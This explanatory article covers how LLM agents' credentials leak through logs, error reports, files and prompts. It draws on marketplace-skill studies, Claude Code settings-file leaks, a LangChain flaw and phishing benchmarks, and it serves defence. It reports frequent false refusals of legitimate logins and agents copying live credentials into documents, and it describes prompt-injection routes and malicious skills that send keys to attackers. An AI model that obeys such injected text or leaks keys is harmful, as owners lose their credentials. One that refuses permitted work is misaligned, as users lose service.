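# Keeping credentials out of reach of LLM agents: import boundaries and leak checks at build time

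## What credentials an agent uses and where they can escape

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and other code carries them out. The model produces only text, so when an agent looks up an invoice or restarts a server, ordinary code calls the other system. That code must prove it has permission by supplying a credential, which is a value that grants access, such as a password, a private key, an API key (a long string that a service issues to a calling program) or a token (a similar string, often with an expiry date and narrower permissions). An agent for an accounts department might need a token for the billing service, a database password, an e-mail login, and an API key for the model provider, which is the company or server that runs the model and receives every prompt.

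Many services require only a key or token. Anyone who obtains a copy can use it from any machine until it expires or its owner revokes it, so the risk depends largely on how many copies exist and who can read them. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) list the places that may keep a copy once a credential enters the model's context, the text the model reads before it replies: conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error payloads. They work for Corvic AI, which sells a credential vault, but the list does not depend on how good the vault is.

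### One tool call

Suppose a user asks the accounts agent which March invoices are still unpaid. The agent has a tool for this, the function `list_invoices`, which the program offers to the model. The function calls a billing service that requires an API key.

The program first builds a prompt from its standing instructions, its tool definitions and the user's message. A credential can get into the prompt if a developer wrote it into the instructions or a tool description for the model to use, or if the user pasted it into the chat. The program then sends the prompt to the model provider, which now has a copy of everything in it.

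The model's reply is a request containing a tool name and arguments, such as `list_invoices` with the month set to March. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model (here Anthropic's Claude) never runs anything itself and never receives the tool's code. It receives the schema, which describes the arguments the tool accepts, and later the result. The model can therefore request the invoices without having the key. But if the schema is badly designed and includes a parameter for the key, the program must give the model the key so that it can fill in that parameter, and every record of the call's arguments will then contain the key.

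Next the program runs the tool. A connector, the code that calls one outside service, fetches the key from the secret store (the code or service that holds credentials), attaches it to a web request and sends the request. During this step the key has to exist in readable form, at least briefly, in the memory of a running process. A log line that prints the outgoing request will copy the key, and so will a cache that files each response under the full address of the request, if the address includes the key.

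Finally, the program turns the billing service's answer into text, normally a list of invoices, and returns it to the model. A carelessly written connector might return the entire response object, which includes a copy of the request, and a failed call returns an error message. Some services take the key as part of the web address. FRED, the economic-data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, does this, as Kenney and colleagues found when their connector put the key in a header and the call failed. If a program has Python's `requests` library raise an exception for a failed call, the exception's message contains the full address. The helper code in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* catches an exception from a tool and passes its type and message to the model. The Python version also writes the exception to the program's log, with its full stack trace (the list of function calls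 in progress). A mistyped date that makes a call fail could therefore put the key in the log and in the next prompt, even though no code deliberately prints it.

In the loop that Anthropic describes, each new request contains the original messages, the model's response and the tool result, so the history grows with every call. If a key appears in the second result of a task with twenty successive tool calls, the program sends it to the provider nineteen times.

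### Where the copies end up

A sink is a place where data leaves a program's control. An agent has four kinds that matter here, and they differ a lot in who can read them and for how long.

**Logs and traces.** A log is a running record of what a program did; a trace records one task step by step, usually with each step's input and output. Agents produce unusually full traces because developers have few other ways to find out why a model did what it did. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes hosted agent sessions in which tracing is on by default and a dashboard displays the recorded inputs and outputs. Sentry, which collects errors and traces from other companies' software, also gathers prompts, tool arguments and tool results by default, as its *Data Privacy* explains. Its servers can remove sensitive values from these fields, but they apply fewer rules there than elsewhere so that conversations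 stay readable. The listed rules cover bearer tokens, e-mail addresses, credit card numbers, bank account numbers and US Social Security numbers, but not passwords or API keys.

Engineers with access to the logging system can typically read its logs, as can any outside company that runs it. How long the logs are kept depends on settings that many teams never change. Sentry keeps logs for 30 days. CloudWatch, Amazon's log service for programs on its cloud, keeps them indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit, according to AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch Agent adds support for Configurable Log Group Retention* (2022).

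**Error messages and reports.** An error message may appear on the user's screen as well as in the prompt. An error report is a bundle of diagnostic data that the program sends to a service such as Sentry when something fails. It can include the local variables of every function that was running, including the billing key if the failing function was the one that attaches it. Sentry's *Scrubbing Sensitive Data* states that the Python library sends all of these values unscrubbed by default. Versions before 3.0 removed the values of variables with names like `password` or `token`. A developer can switch name-based filtering back on, but it checks only variable names, so it would catch a variable called `api_key` and probably miss one called `url` whose value ends in the key.

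Error reports also include data from other sinks. Sentry's library attaches recent log lines to each report, so a key in a local log can reach an outside company when an unrelated error occurs an hour later. Sentry's *Data Collected* also lists the URLs of incoming and outgoing requests, though the library filters parameters with sensitive names. Everyone with access to the error tracker can read the reports, as can the company that runs it. Sentry keeps errors for 30 days on its Developer plan and 90 days on its other plans.

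**Files.** Agents write more to disk than most programs do: cached responses, session transcripts, saved settings, notes the model keeps for later sessions, and source code the model wrote. These files stay on disk until someone or something deletes them. Anyone with access to the disk or its backups can read any credentials in them, and so can the agent if it has a tool that opens files. A developer may also add such a file to a code repository by accident.

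Hosted services keep files too. Under the terms in *API and data retention*, Anthropic keeps transcripts of the agents it hosts until the customer deletes them, and uploaded files until they are deleted or reach a configured expiry date. Organisations can also use Anthropic's Compliance API to retrieve transcripts of sessions run on a user's own machine in apps such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years by default.

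How long a model provider keeps prompts and responses depends on the company, the feature and sometimes the model. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may hold prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, or longer if it needs to comply with the law or protect its services. It keeps stored conversations until the customer deletes them. Anthropic retains no prompts or outputs by default, except for a group of recent models (Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among them) for which it requires 30-day retention. If its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the text for up to two years, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a retention period of five years for data that customers submit with ratings or bug reports, so a credential in a failed session could be kept that long if a developer reports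 the failure.

Automated systems review the text first. Anthropic's safety systems assess the text it retains for that group of models. OpenAI reserves the right to have people review content its classifiers flag, for certain customers whose content it would otherwise not keep. A provider has little motive to misuse a customer's billing key, and may well guard its storage better than the customer guards a log server. But the customer cannot inspect the provider's copies or be sure when the last one is deleted. The only reliable remedy is to revoke the key, which requires someone to notice the leak first.

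### Three ways it happens

A leak can come from a programmer's mistake, from a model that follows the wrong instructions, or from hostile code inside the program. Most automatic checks against leaks happen before the program runs, and their effectiveness varies greatly with the cause. An import is a statement in one source file that loads code from another. A build is the automated process that turns source files into a runnable program, usually with a round of tests. Continuous integration means running the build and its checks on a shared server whenever a developer proposes a change, so that a failed check can keep the change out of the main copy of the code.

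Credentials can leak by mistake, without an attacker. A log line can print a request, an exception can include a web address, or someone can forget to turn off a debugging setting such as `ANTHROPIC_LOG`, a variable that can make Anthropic's Python, TypeScript and Java libraries log the details of requests and responses. These faults are in the code or its configuration, and many recur whenever the same conditions do, so they are the easiest target for a check at build time. If the code that builds prompts cannot import the secret store, a developer cannot accidentally fetch a key in that code.

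Prompt injection is text in material the model reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. An attacker might write in an invoice's notes field that the assistant must open the settings file and e-mail its contents to a given address. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's account of the problem for the security company Sophos, describes the best-known cases as still being research demonstrations, though a Google study found 32% more malicious attempts in public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. Human testers got past all twelve defences that one group of researchers examined, so it seems prudent to assume that the model will sometimes obey. It can then give away only what is in its context or what its tools can reach, so the structure of the code still matters. The same limit applies when a model repeats a key by mistake, with no attacker involved.

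Hostile code might arrive in a library that an attacker has tampered with, or the model might write it, under injection, for an agent that runs generated programs. Such code can have all the permissions of the process it runs in. It can read environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program, and a common place for keys), search the process's memory and open its own connection to the attacker, so it doesn't need a log or a prompt to leak a credential. It can also ignore import rules, which describe how cooperative programmers should arrange their files. McKerchar therefore separates two goals, keeping credentials out of the model's context and keeping them away from the running agent. Careful arrangement of one program can achieve the first, but the second requires keeping the credential in another process.

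### The claim to test

The claim is that no path through the program lets a credential reach a log or trace, an error message or report, a file, or the model provider. It needs some limits before anyone can test it. It covers only credentials in the secret store, because no arrangement of code can stop a user from pasting a password into a chat or a tool from returning a document that contains one. If the secret store is an encrypted file, keeping credentials there does not count as an escape. Neither does sending the billing key to the billing service, which the connector must do. The model provider must receive its own API key in a header of each request as proof of identity, so for that key the claim is only that it stays out of the prompt.

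The claim also doesn't cover misuse. An agent that never sees the billing key can still cancel every invoice if its tools allow it. Kenney and colleagues stress this limit, as does McKerchar.

Even this narrow claim is much harder to establish than the absence of secrets from the source code. A scanner can read all the source code in one pass, and although it may miss a credential in an unfamiliar format, its result holds until somebody edits the code. A well-run agent would pass such a scan anyway, because the key arrives only when the program runs. Where the key goes after that depends on every library the program uses, on its settings, and on failures that may occur once a year. For example, a team that upgraded Sentry's library to version 3.0 and kept the default settings could begin sending unfiltered local variables to an outside company without having edited its own code.

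A credential can also change form as it moves through the system. HTTP Basic authentication joins a user name and password and encodes them as a different string, so searching the logs for the password would not find it. The model may also choose different tools, in a different order, when it gets the same question again, so one clean run is weak evidence that the next will be clean. Even many clean runs cannot prove that the agent never leaks a credential, though a single leak disproves it. Static analysis can in principle cover every path through the code, but it relies on a simplified representation of the program that may omit a library or a setting. Testing the real program includes these but covers only the paths taken during the test.

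## Leaks found in published agent code and in use

A single confirmed leak disproves the claim for the agent concerned. Nearly all the leaks found so far turned up in places that anyone can search, such as marketplaces for agent add-ons, code-hosting sites and package registries. Outsiders cannot search a company's logs, its error reports or the prompts it sent to a model provider. Public counts therefore include many credentials in files and hardly any in the other sinks, and they cannot give a leak rate for private, carefully built agents. Security companies that sell leak detection or related products also did much of the counting.

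### Skills on a public marketplace

A skill is an add-on for an agent, made up of written instructions, usually in a file called `SKILL.md`, and often some scripts. The agent framework, which connects the model to its tools, puts the instructions into the model's context, and the scripts run when the model calls them. In many frameworks, the scripts run directly on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so they can read the user's environment variables and settings files.

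Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that SkillsMP, a large open marketplace, held on 12 February 2026. They defined a leak as any exposure of a credential to a recipient or channel that the skill neither declared nor needed for its stated purpose.

They first narrowed the sample without running any of the skills. They searched for signs of credentials, such as the prefixes of well-known key formats and variable names like `SECRET`, and dropped the 8,343 skills that had none. They then used a program to scan the written instructions three sentences at a time, and kept a skill if a credential term appeared near a verb such as "send" or "log", or if the wording resembled a prompt injection or a ploy to obtain someone's key. They also kept a skill if a credential appeared in a script's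 call to a function that transmits data, writes a log or handles a file. That left 3,156 candidates.

The researchers then ran each candidate in its own isolated container, with Claude Code as the agent. They supplied realistic false credentials through environment variables, settings files and, where a skill documented them, runtime arguments. Each credential carried a marker unique to the skill, so they could trace any copy to its source. They recorded network traffic, file writes, system calls and printed output, and limited each run to two minutes. Planted-leak tests of a team's own agent also use marked false credentials.

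The researchers ran six rounds with each skill because an agent may behave differently each time. In three rounds, the agent received an ordinary request based on the skill's advertised purpose. In the other three, material that the skill read, such as a web page, contained an instruction to output the API key. The researchers never asked the agent directly to reveal a credential. They flagged a skill if it exposed one in at least two ordinary rounds or at least one attack round, reasoning that one successful attack is enough to prove a weakness. This left 1,427 skills.

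The sandbox could not distinguish theft from a normal authenticated request, since both send a credential over the network. So three of the researchers reviewed all 1,427 skills by hand, comparing each one's behavior with its documentation. The paper calls the negligent skills "vulnerable".

| Behaviour in the sandbox | Benign | Negligent | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed a credential in at least two ordinary rounds, never under attack | 907 | 181 | 11 |
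| Exposed one in at least two ordinary rounds and at least one attack round | 0 | 19 | 72 |
| Exposed one in at most one ordinary round and at least one attack round | 0 | 237 | 0 |
| Total | 907 | 437 | 83 |

The 907 benign skills, almost two thirds of those flagged, were sending a credential to a service they openly use. A team that tests its own agent can more easily tell such cases from leaks, because it knows in advance which service should receive which key.

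The remaining 520 skills make up 3.1% of the sample. That figure probably understates the problem on SkillsMP. The code filter recognised a credential only if it appeared directly in a suspicious call, so it could miss a script that copied a key into a variable `x` and then sent `x`. Six two-minute runs will also miss code that executes only under rare conditions.

The 237 skills in the third row are harder to interpret because the agent could run shell commands and reach the false credentials that way. An injected instruction might therefore have succeeded whatever the skill's code did. Chen and colleagues don't describe a comparison run in which the agent read the same hostile page without the skill, so some of these cases may be weaknesses of the agent rather than the skill.

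The paper reports that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution, which is also hard to reconcile with the table, where only 283 leaked in at least two ordinary rounds. It says the other 54 show no leak at runtime, although every skill reached manual review because the sandbox had flagged it. The paper does not explain this. The counts of flaws in the code are more useful than the figures for how easily an attacker could exploit them.

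### Printed output that goes back to the model

The 437 negligent skills contained 1,371 separate issues, and 1,007 of these (73.5%), found in 352 of the skills, involved printed or logged output. The paper sometimes gives 73.5% as the share of all issues, but the total including malicious skills is 1,708, so the share is 59%.

The usual cause is a leftover debugging line. A developer prints the token to check that a login worked, then forgets to delete the line before publishing. In an ordinary program, the token would appear in the terminal of whoever ran the script. But an agent typically runs the script from a command shell, and the framework captures everything it prints to standard output (stdout) as the result. The framework then adds that text to the model's context, so the token also goes to the model provider.

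One skill in the sample, `google-workspace`, connects an agent to Google's office applications. Its code printed an access token and a refresh token, which lets a program get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak in the sandbox and point out that someone could retrieve the tokens by asking the agent to show them. But on a developer's own machine, the person asking is normally the owner of the tokens. An outsider would need a prompt injection, access to a stored transcript, or an agent that serves several people from the same context.

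The next most common fault was a credential written directly into the skill's source code or documentation, with 249 issues in 107 skills. Commit messages showed signs of AI assistance in 72% of these cases, but the paper gives no comparable figure for skills without leaks, so this does not show that AI assistance made the fault more likely. Another 110 issues involved credentials passed in command-line arguments or web addresses, where other programs may read them or logs may record them. The last five involved stray files, such as a private signing key that a skill for packaging Mac applications wrote to a temporary folder every user of the machine could read.

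Developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases after Chen and colleagues reported them. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks (independent copies of a code repository), because deleting a credential from the original doesn't delete it from the copies. Removing a published key from the source is therefore no substitute for revoking it.

The researchers judged that 397 of the 520 cases became visible only when they considered the instructions and the code together, which suggests that reading the code alone would miss most of them. A line that prints a token looks like a minor fault until the reader knows that the agent will run the script and pass its output to the model. But a team that builds its own agent knows this and can set its checks to treat every print statement in a tool as a sink.

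### Passwords in Claude Code's settings files

Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs most shell commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project folder. GitLab's guide *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* includes two examples of such rules. One is a pattern that allows any command starting with `npm test`. The other is a complete command for sending a web request, including an access token, which Claude Code saves in the file with the rest of the command.

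The file is supposed to stay on the developer's machine. When Claude Code creates the file, it adds the filename to the developer's personal list of files that Git, the version-control system, should ignore, but not to the project's own list. According to Apiiro, an application-security company quoted in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, the personal list gives no protection if someone clones the project on another machine, if the folder becomes a repository later, or if someone has already committed the file.

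Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the file. iTnews reported in *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* that 1,122 of them held at least one real secret, and that Apiiro counted 1,379 distinct secrets. These included 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Older versions of the file, shared settings files and saved chat transcripts brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials still worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

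About 1.1% of the files contained a secret. This figure covers only files that had reached a public repository, so it is not the rate among all Claude Code users, and nobody knows how many similar files are on private machines. The risk seems to grow with use. Larger files normally hold more saved commands, and Apiiro found a secret in about one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 of those smaller than 500 bytes, according to IT之家's *官方正在修复*, a Chinese news report.

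Ordinary secret scanners missed many of these credentials because they look mainly for recognisable formats, such as a provider's prefix or a long random string. But a database password in the middle of a command may be an ordinary word. Two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the 1,122 files.

Lakera, another security company, had already found the same settings file in packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. Of about 46,500 packages it scanned, 428 contained the file, and 33 of those files contained credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). That is about one file in 13, a much higher rate than Apiiro's. The two companies searched different collections, so the difference in rates may be weak evidence of how developers behave.

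GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, found a much larger total when it counted the credentials in everything pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files that developers had since deleted. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves a la vista de cualquiera en GitHub* (2026) reports 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects, of which 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them. GitGuardian also found 613 secrets in packaged programs on Docker Hub, a public distribution site. Deleting the file from the original project doesn't remove the secret from these programs. The monthly number of leaks on GitHub peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

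Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, responded that the program excludes the file from Git when it creates it, so people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in. GitGuardian disputes this. In all of the roughly 3,000 occurrences it examined, the secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. This is good evidence that Claude Code wrote the secrets into the files, but it doesn't show how each file got into Git, since a developer could have created the file by hand and Claude Code could have added rules to it later. However, Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets. Cherny said his team was looking into ways to prevent the problem, including built-in secret scanning.

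These leaks belong in the files category, but the file was probably not the first sink. The model writes the commands that Claude Code asks permission to run, and it can include a password only if the password is in its context. The model provider would therefore have received the credential before it reached the settings file. The user may have pasted it into the chat, or the agent may have read it in a project file. Radware's *The New .env* describes one such source, the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of every session. Some developers put secrets in these files, and the agent then sends the secrets to the model.

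### A path from the model's reply to an environment variable

In the leaks described so far, either a program printed the credential or the model already had it. A flaw in LangChain, a framework for building agents, instead let text from the model fetch a credential the model had never seen.

A framework often has to save a message or pass it between parts of a program. It does this by serialising the message, which means converting it to text, and later loading the text to rebuild the original. LangChain labels its own objects in that text with a reserved key, `lc`. One kind of labelled object is a placeholder for a secret, which contains the name of an environment variable. The loading function could replace the placeholder with the variable's value, so a saved file could refer to an API key without containing it.

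*CVE-2025-68664*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attributes the problem to the functions that save data. They did not escape ordinary data that contained the reserved key, meaning they did not mark it as plain content. The loading function could then treat an imitation placeholder as a real one.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) identifies fields in the model's response as the most common attack route. An attacker uses prompt injection to make the model write a fake placeholder, which names an environment variable, into one of these fields. The program then serialises the response, perhaps to stream it to the user or save the conversation. When the program loads it again, LangChain reads the environment variable and inserts its value. The old default settings allowed this.

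In the advisory's example, the secret ends up in the program's data. If that data is part of the conversation history, the program will probably send the secret to the model provider with the next prompt. A program that records its messages could also copy the secret into a trace. The flaw also let an attacker create certain LangChain objects, some of which make network calls when they start up, and those calls might leak the secret more directly.

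LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. The saving functions now escape the reserved key, and the loading function no longer reads secrets from the environment unless a developer enables this. Cyata, the security company that announced the discovery, stresses that the flaw was in LangChain's core package, not in an optional integration. A later release fixed a related way to bypass the check on secret placeholders, according to an advisory published by GitLab. These records include code showing that secrets could leak this way, but no count of victims.

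Claude Code's GitHub Action runs the agent in a project's build pipeline. Microsoft (2026) found that it could also expose the pipeline's secrets through environment variables when the agent processed untrusted content from GitHub.

### Would an import boundary have stopped these leaks?

An import boundary is a rule that modules in one part of a program may not import modules in another, directly or through other modules. Here it would separate the secret store and the connectors from the model-facing layer, the code that builds prompts, calls the model, reads its replies and returns tool results to it. None of the studies tested such a rule, and the available evidence doesn't clearly show that it would have prevented any of these leaks on its own, partly because most of the agents involved can run shell commands or other people's scripts, where an import boundary helps little. It suits an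 agent with a fixed set of tools, like the accounts agent with its `list_invoices` function, but no public count covers agents of that kind.

**Printed output from skills.** The model-facing layer runs a skill's script as a separate program instead of importing it, and reads whatever the script prints. If the script prints a token, the token reaches the model provider even though an import check would pass. It would help more if the framework accepted only a defined result and sent all other output to a local log. A forgotten print statement would then still leak the token, but to a log that usually has fewer readers.

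An import boundary might have helped in the cases where scripts print their entire configuration for diagnosis. If the diagnostic code could not import the module that loads credentials, it would have less to print. But many skills take their keys from environment variables, which any code in the process can read without importing a secret store. Chen and colleagues do not say how many leaks came from configuration dumps.

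**Credentials in a skill's source code.** These credentials are in files, so there is no secret store for an import boundary to protect. Until a developer moves them into one, a scanner that reads the source is the more useful check.

**Claude Code's settings files.** When Claude Code saved the permission rule, the credential was already part of a command the model had written. The code that saves permissions handled it as ordinary text and didn't need to import a secret store. Apiiro advises developers to put the name of an environment variable in the command and keep the value in a secrets manager, so that the saved rule contains only the name. An agent with shell access could still print the variable, so this protects the settings file better than it protects the model's context.

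**The LangChain flaw.** The framework itself read the environment, and the model-facing layer has to import the framework to do its work. An import rule about the team's own modules would have allowed this. If the team had kept the billing key in a separate secret store and never in the process's environment, the imitation placeholder could not have fetched it. The model provider's API key would probably still be exposed, because programs commonly keep it in an environment variable.

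**Malicious skills and the build pipeline.** Chen and colleagues found 68 skills that sent credentials directly to an attacker's server rather than through a log, a file or the model provider. Import rules do not stop such code, or an agent that follows injected instructions in a build pipeline, if the agent has a shell and the secrets are in its environment.

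## Experiments on models that are given credentials

In most of the leaks described so far, the credential was already in the model's context or one command away. That would matter less if developers could rely on the model not to leak it. Several research groups have tested this by giving models fake credentials or private records, setting them ordinary tasks and counting how often the data went somewhere it shouldn't. In all of these experiments, the model holds the secret or can fetch it with a tool, so the results don't apply to an agent whose model has only a handle. A handle is a name, such as `billing_readonly`, that stands for a credential and is useless outside the system.

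### Real and false login pages

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026) tested seven models on phishing, in which a fake page imitates a real service to collect passwords. In a local simulator, each model had invented account data for fictional organizations such as banks, shops and health services, and tools to open web pages, submit forms and answer e-mail. Each phishing case had a legitimate counterpart, to test whether a model that withheld a password from the fake page would still enter it on the real one.

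In the directed setting, the user gives the agent a web address and asks it to sign in. In the autonomous setting, the user gives the agent the details of all the accounts and asks it to sort an inbox. One message in the inbox leads to a login page, though nobody has asked the agent to log in. Each fake page has one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelled domain, a numeric address, a certificate warning or a connection without HTTPS encryption.

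A leak is a phishing run in which the agent submits any of the invented account data to the false page. The researchers compared the submitted values with that data and ignored what the agent said it had done. A false refusal is a legitimate run in which the agent submits no form, whatever its reason. Neither measure covers disclosure to the model provider, which receives the account data in the prompt even when the agent spots the false page.

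| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

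The seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked in 76.7% of directed phishing runs. Every model leaked in both settings.

Claude Opus 4.8 shows the trade-off most clearly. Between the directed setting and the autonomous one, its leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but its false refusal rate rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. An agent that never submitted anything would have a leak rate of 0% and a false refusal rate of 100%, so Opus probably leaked less in the autonomous setting mainly because it rarely acted. Ahmed and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of phishing runs without a leak and the share of legitimate runs with a submission. An agent that never acts would get 50%. Opus fell from 81.1% to 54.9%, while GPT-5-mini stayed at about 71% in both settings.

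The autonomous refusal figures are a bit harsh, though, because an agent counts as refusing if it reports an unpaid bill and leaves the login to the user. The user asked only for a sorted inbox, and many users would prefer to be told about the bill and log in themselves.

The directed leak rates also depend on a strict rule that counts the correct domain as unauthorised if the connection is unencrypted. Opus submitted data in 90.6% of those cases, but in 9.4% of the cases with a misspelled domain. Without the unencrypted cases, its directed leak rate would be about 23%, and Sonnet 5's would be about 10% instead of 19.9%. Others on the network may read a password sent unencrypted, but sending it that way is a different mistake from giving it to an impostor.

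Even a 1.8% success rate is significant if an attacker can send many messages. If each phishing e-mail independently had a 1.8% chance of success, an attacker who sent fifty would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Instructions and address checks

General advice to act safely and use good judgement did little in the directed setting. Opus leaked in 46.9% of phishing runs without the advice and 53.6% with it. Giving the model the service's official domain and telling it to compare that with the page's domain worked much better. Opus's leaks fell to 12.0% and its false refusals from 18.8% to zero. For GPT-5-mini, leaks fell from 71.9% to 22.4% and false refusals from 25.0% to 1.6%. Five of the seven models improved on both measures, so reducing leaks doesn't have to increase false refusals when the model has the facts it needs.

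A tool that checks the address against the official domain had similar effects. With this tool, both Claude models still leaked credentials in 12.5% of phishing runs, the same as the share of cases with an unencrypted connection. Ahmed and colleagues found that models usually compare the domain and ignore the encryption, so these cases may well account for all the remaining leaks. A few lines of ordinary code could check both the domain and the encryption without relying on the model.

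Measures that only urged caution often made the agent refuse legitimate requests. When users asked GPT-5-mini to vet the address first, its directed leaks fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but its false refusals rose from zero to 46.9%. In the autonomous setting, a written policy allowed the agent to release data only to official domains. Under this policy, Gemini's leaks fell from 16.7% to 6.2%, but its false refusals rose from 31.2% to 87.5%. GPT-5.6-luna leaked less and also made fewer false refusals.

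In a third setting, a phishing message concerned a real task, such as paying a bill, and the agent could find the genuine address elsewhere. The best model, GPT-5-mini, signed in safely at the genuine address in 27.7% of the cases where this was possible. Opus leaked no credentials in the 832 phishing cases in this part of the benchmark, but it also never reached the genuine page, and it submitted nothing in 91.7% of the legitimate cases. If the cases were independent and typical, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.4%.

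1Password (2026), which sells a password manager, built a similar benchmark called SCAM. Safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%, and 1Password reports that every model made at least one critical error, such as one that would have exposed a password. The company then gave the models a 1,200-word document on how to think about threats, and critical errors across all models fell from 65 to 2. According to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, some models identify phishing sites almost perfectly when asked, but fall for the same scams when acting as agents. The document may work by getting models to use what they already know. This is the best evidence here that instructing models helps, but 1Password wrote both the document and the test, so the document may work better on this test than against real attacks.

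### Copies in documents, messages and logs

A credential can also leak when nobody is trying to steal it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes tests of agents with simulated e-mail, calendars and documents. In one case, an agent read a project's settings for a task, and the credentials stayed in its context. When the user later asked for a document that gave the database host and API address, the agent also copied in the live credentials. Agents also displayed credentials when a user asked to see everything configured in the project. Instructions about phishing would not obviously help in either case.

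Some systems divide the work among several agents, which adds places where copies of a secret can end up. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) studied pairs of agents in which a coordinator delegates work to a second agent. It used medical, financial, legal and company records instead of API keys, and models from 2024, so its leak rates don't carry over to credentials or to current models, but the locations of the leaks are more informative. The study counted a leak whenever an agent passed on information that the task didn't require. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three.

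Across 4,979 runs, the final answer contained a leak in 27.2%, and messages between the agents contained one in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, the messages or shared memory contained a leak but the final answer did not. This figure is a share of all runs, although the paper describes it as a share of violations. These runs make up about 60% of the runs with a leak, so a team that checked only final answers would have missed more than half. Each message between agents is also part of a prompt, so any credential in it goes to the model provider.

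El Yagoubi and colleagues also checked tool inputs and logs in 100 scenarios for each model. Agents sent unneeded data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, and the logs contained such data more often because they recorded the model's reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, leaked through tool inputs in 74% of scenarios and through logs in 85%.

A filter protects only the channel where a developer installs it. In a separate test without attacks, a filter on final answers cut leaks there from 48% to 1% but left the rate of internal leaks at 31%. The researchers then built a filter for the messages and memory, which reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the information that the filter removed. Filtering credentials might reduce task completion less, since another agent rarely needs to read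 an API key. Credentials should also be easier to find than medical facts, because a paraphrased key doesn't work, while 82% of the leaks that the researchers classified by type were paraphrases.

### Stopping a secret while the model writes

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, did use credentials. Four small open models took turns as planner, researcher, coder and executor, and each added its output to a shared text that the next one read. Suppose the researcher opens a settings file to find a fault, and the file contains a key. The key enters the shared text, the coder may copy it into a program, and the executor may repeat it in the final answer. If each later agent *j* has probability *p*<sub>*j*</sub> of repeating the key, and these events are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

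1 − ∏(1 − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>).

With three later agents and a 10% chance for each, that is 27%.

With no defence, the models' final output contained a secret in 71.2% of 2,000 synthetic tasks. The rate was 70.4% for requests with little or no hostile intent and 73.5% for explicit attempts to extract credentials. For these models, having access to the secret seems to have mattered far more than whether the request was an attack. But the researchers designed the tasks to make models reveal secrets, so 71.2% is not an estimate of how often agents leak them in ordinary use.

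Their defence, PRISM, checks a language model's output as it is generated. The model produces text in short fragments and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment. In open-ended writing, several fragments are usually plausible, but when the model is copying a key, one fragment at each step has nearly all the probability. PRISM combines this drop in uncertainty with other signs, such as text formatted like a key, to give each fragment a risk score between 0 and 1. It allows fragments that score below 0.3, masks those from 0.3 up to 0.6, and stops the output at 0.6 or above. Afterwards, a second check compares eight-character pieces of the output with stored fingerprints of the known secrets.

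No secret appeared in the final output of any of the 2,000 tasks with PRISM running. The best alternative, a trained model that labels suspicious spans after the text is complete, left leaks in 15.0% of tasks. Instructing the models not to reveal secrets left leaks in 49.3%, and the scanner TruffleHog left them in 64.2%. PRISM also detected at least 95.9% of secrets under each of eight changes in format. Detection by another scanner, detect-secrets, fell from 98.6% to 4.1% when the secrets had a space after every four characters.

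How much this protection interferes with outputs is unclear because some of the figures don't fit together. Tapwal and colleagues report that 67.9% of outputs scored high enough for PRISM to stop them, but that it modified only 10.7%. If 71.2% of tasks leak without a defence, it's hard to see how changing 10.7% of outputs could prevent every leak. The paper also reports no interference with clean outputs, although 30.8% of them scored high enough that PRISM should have stopped them.

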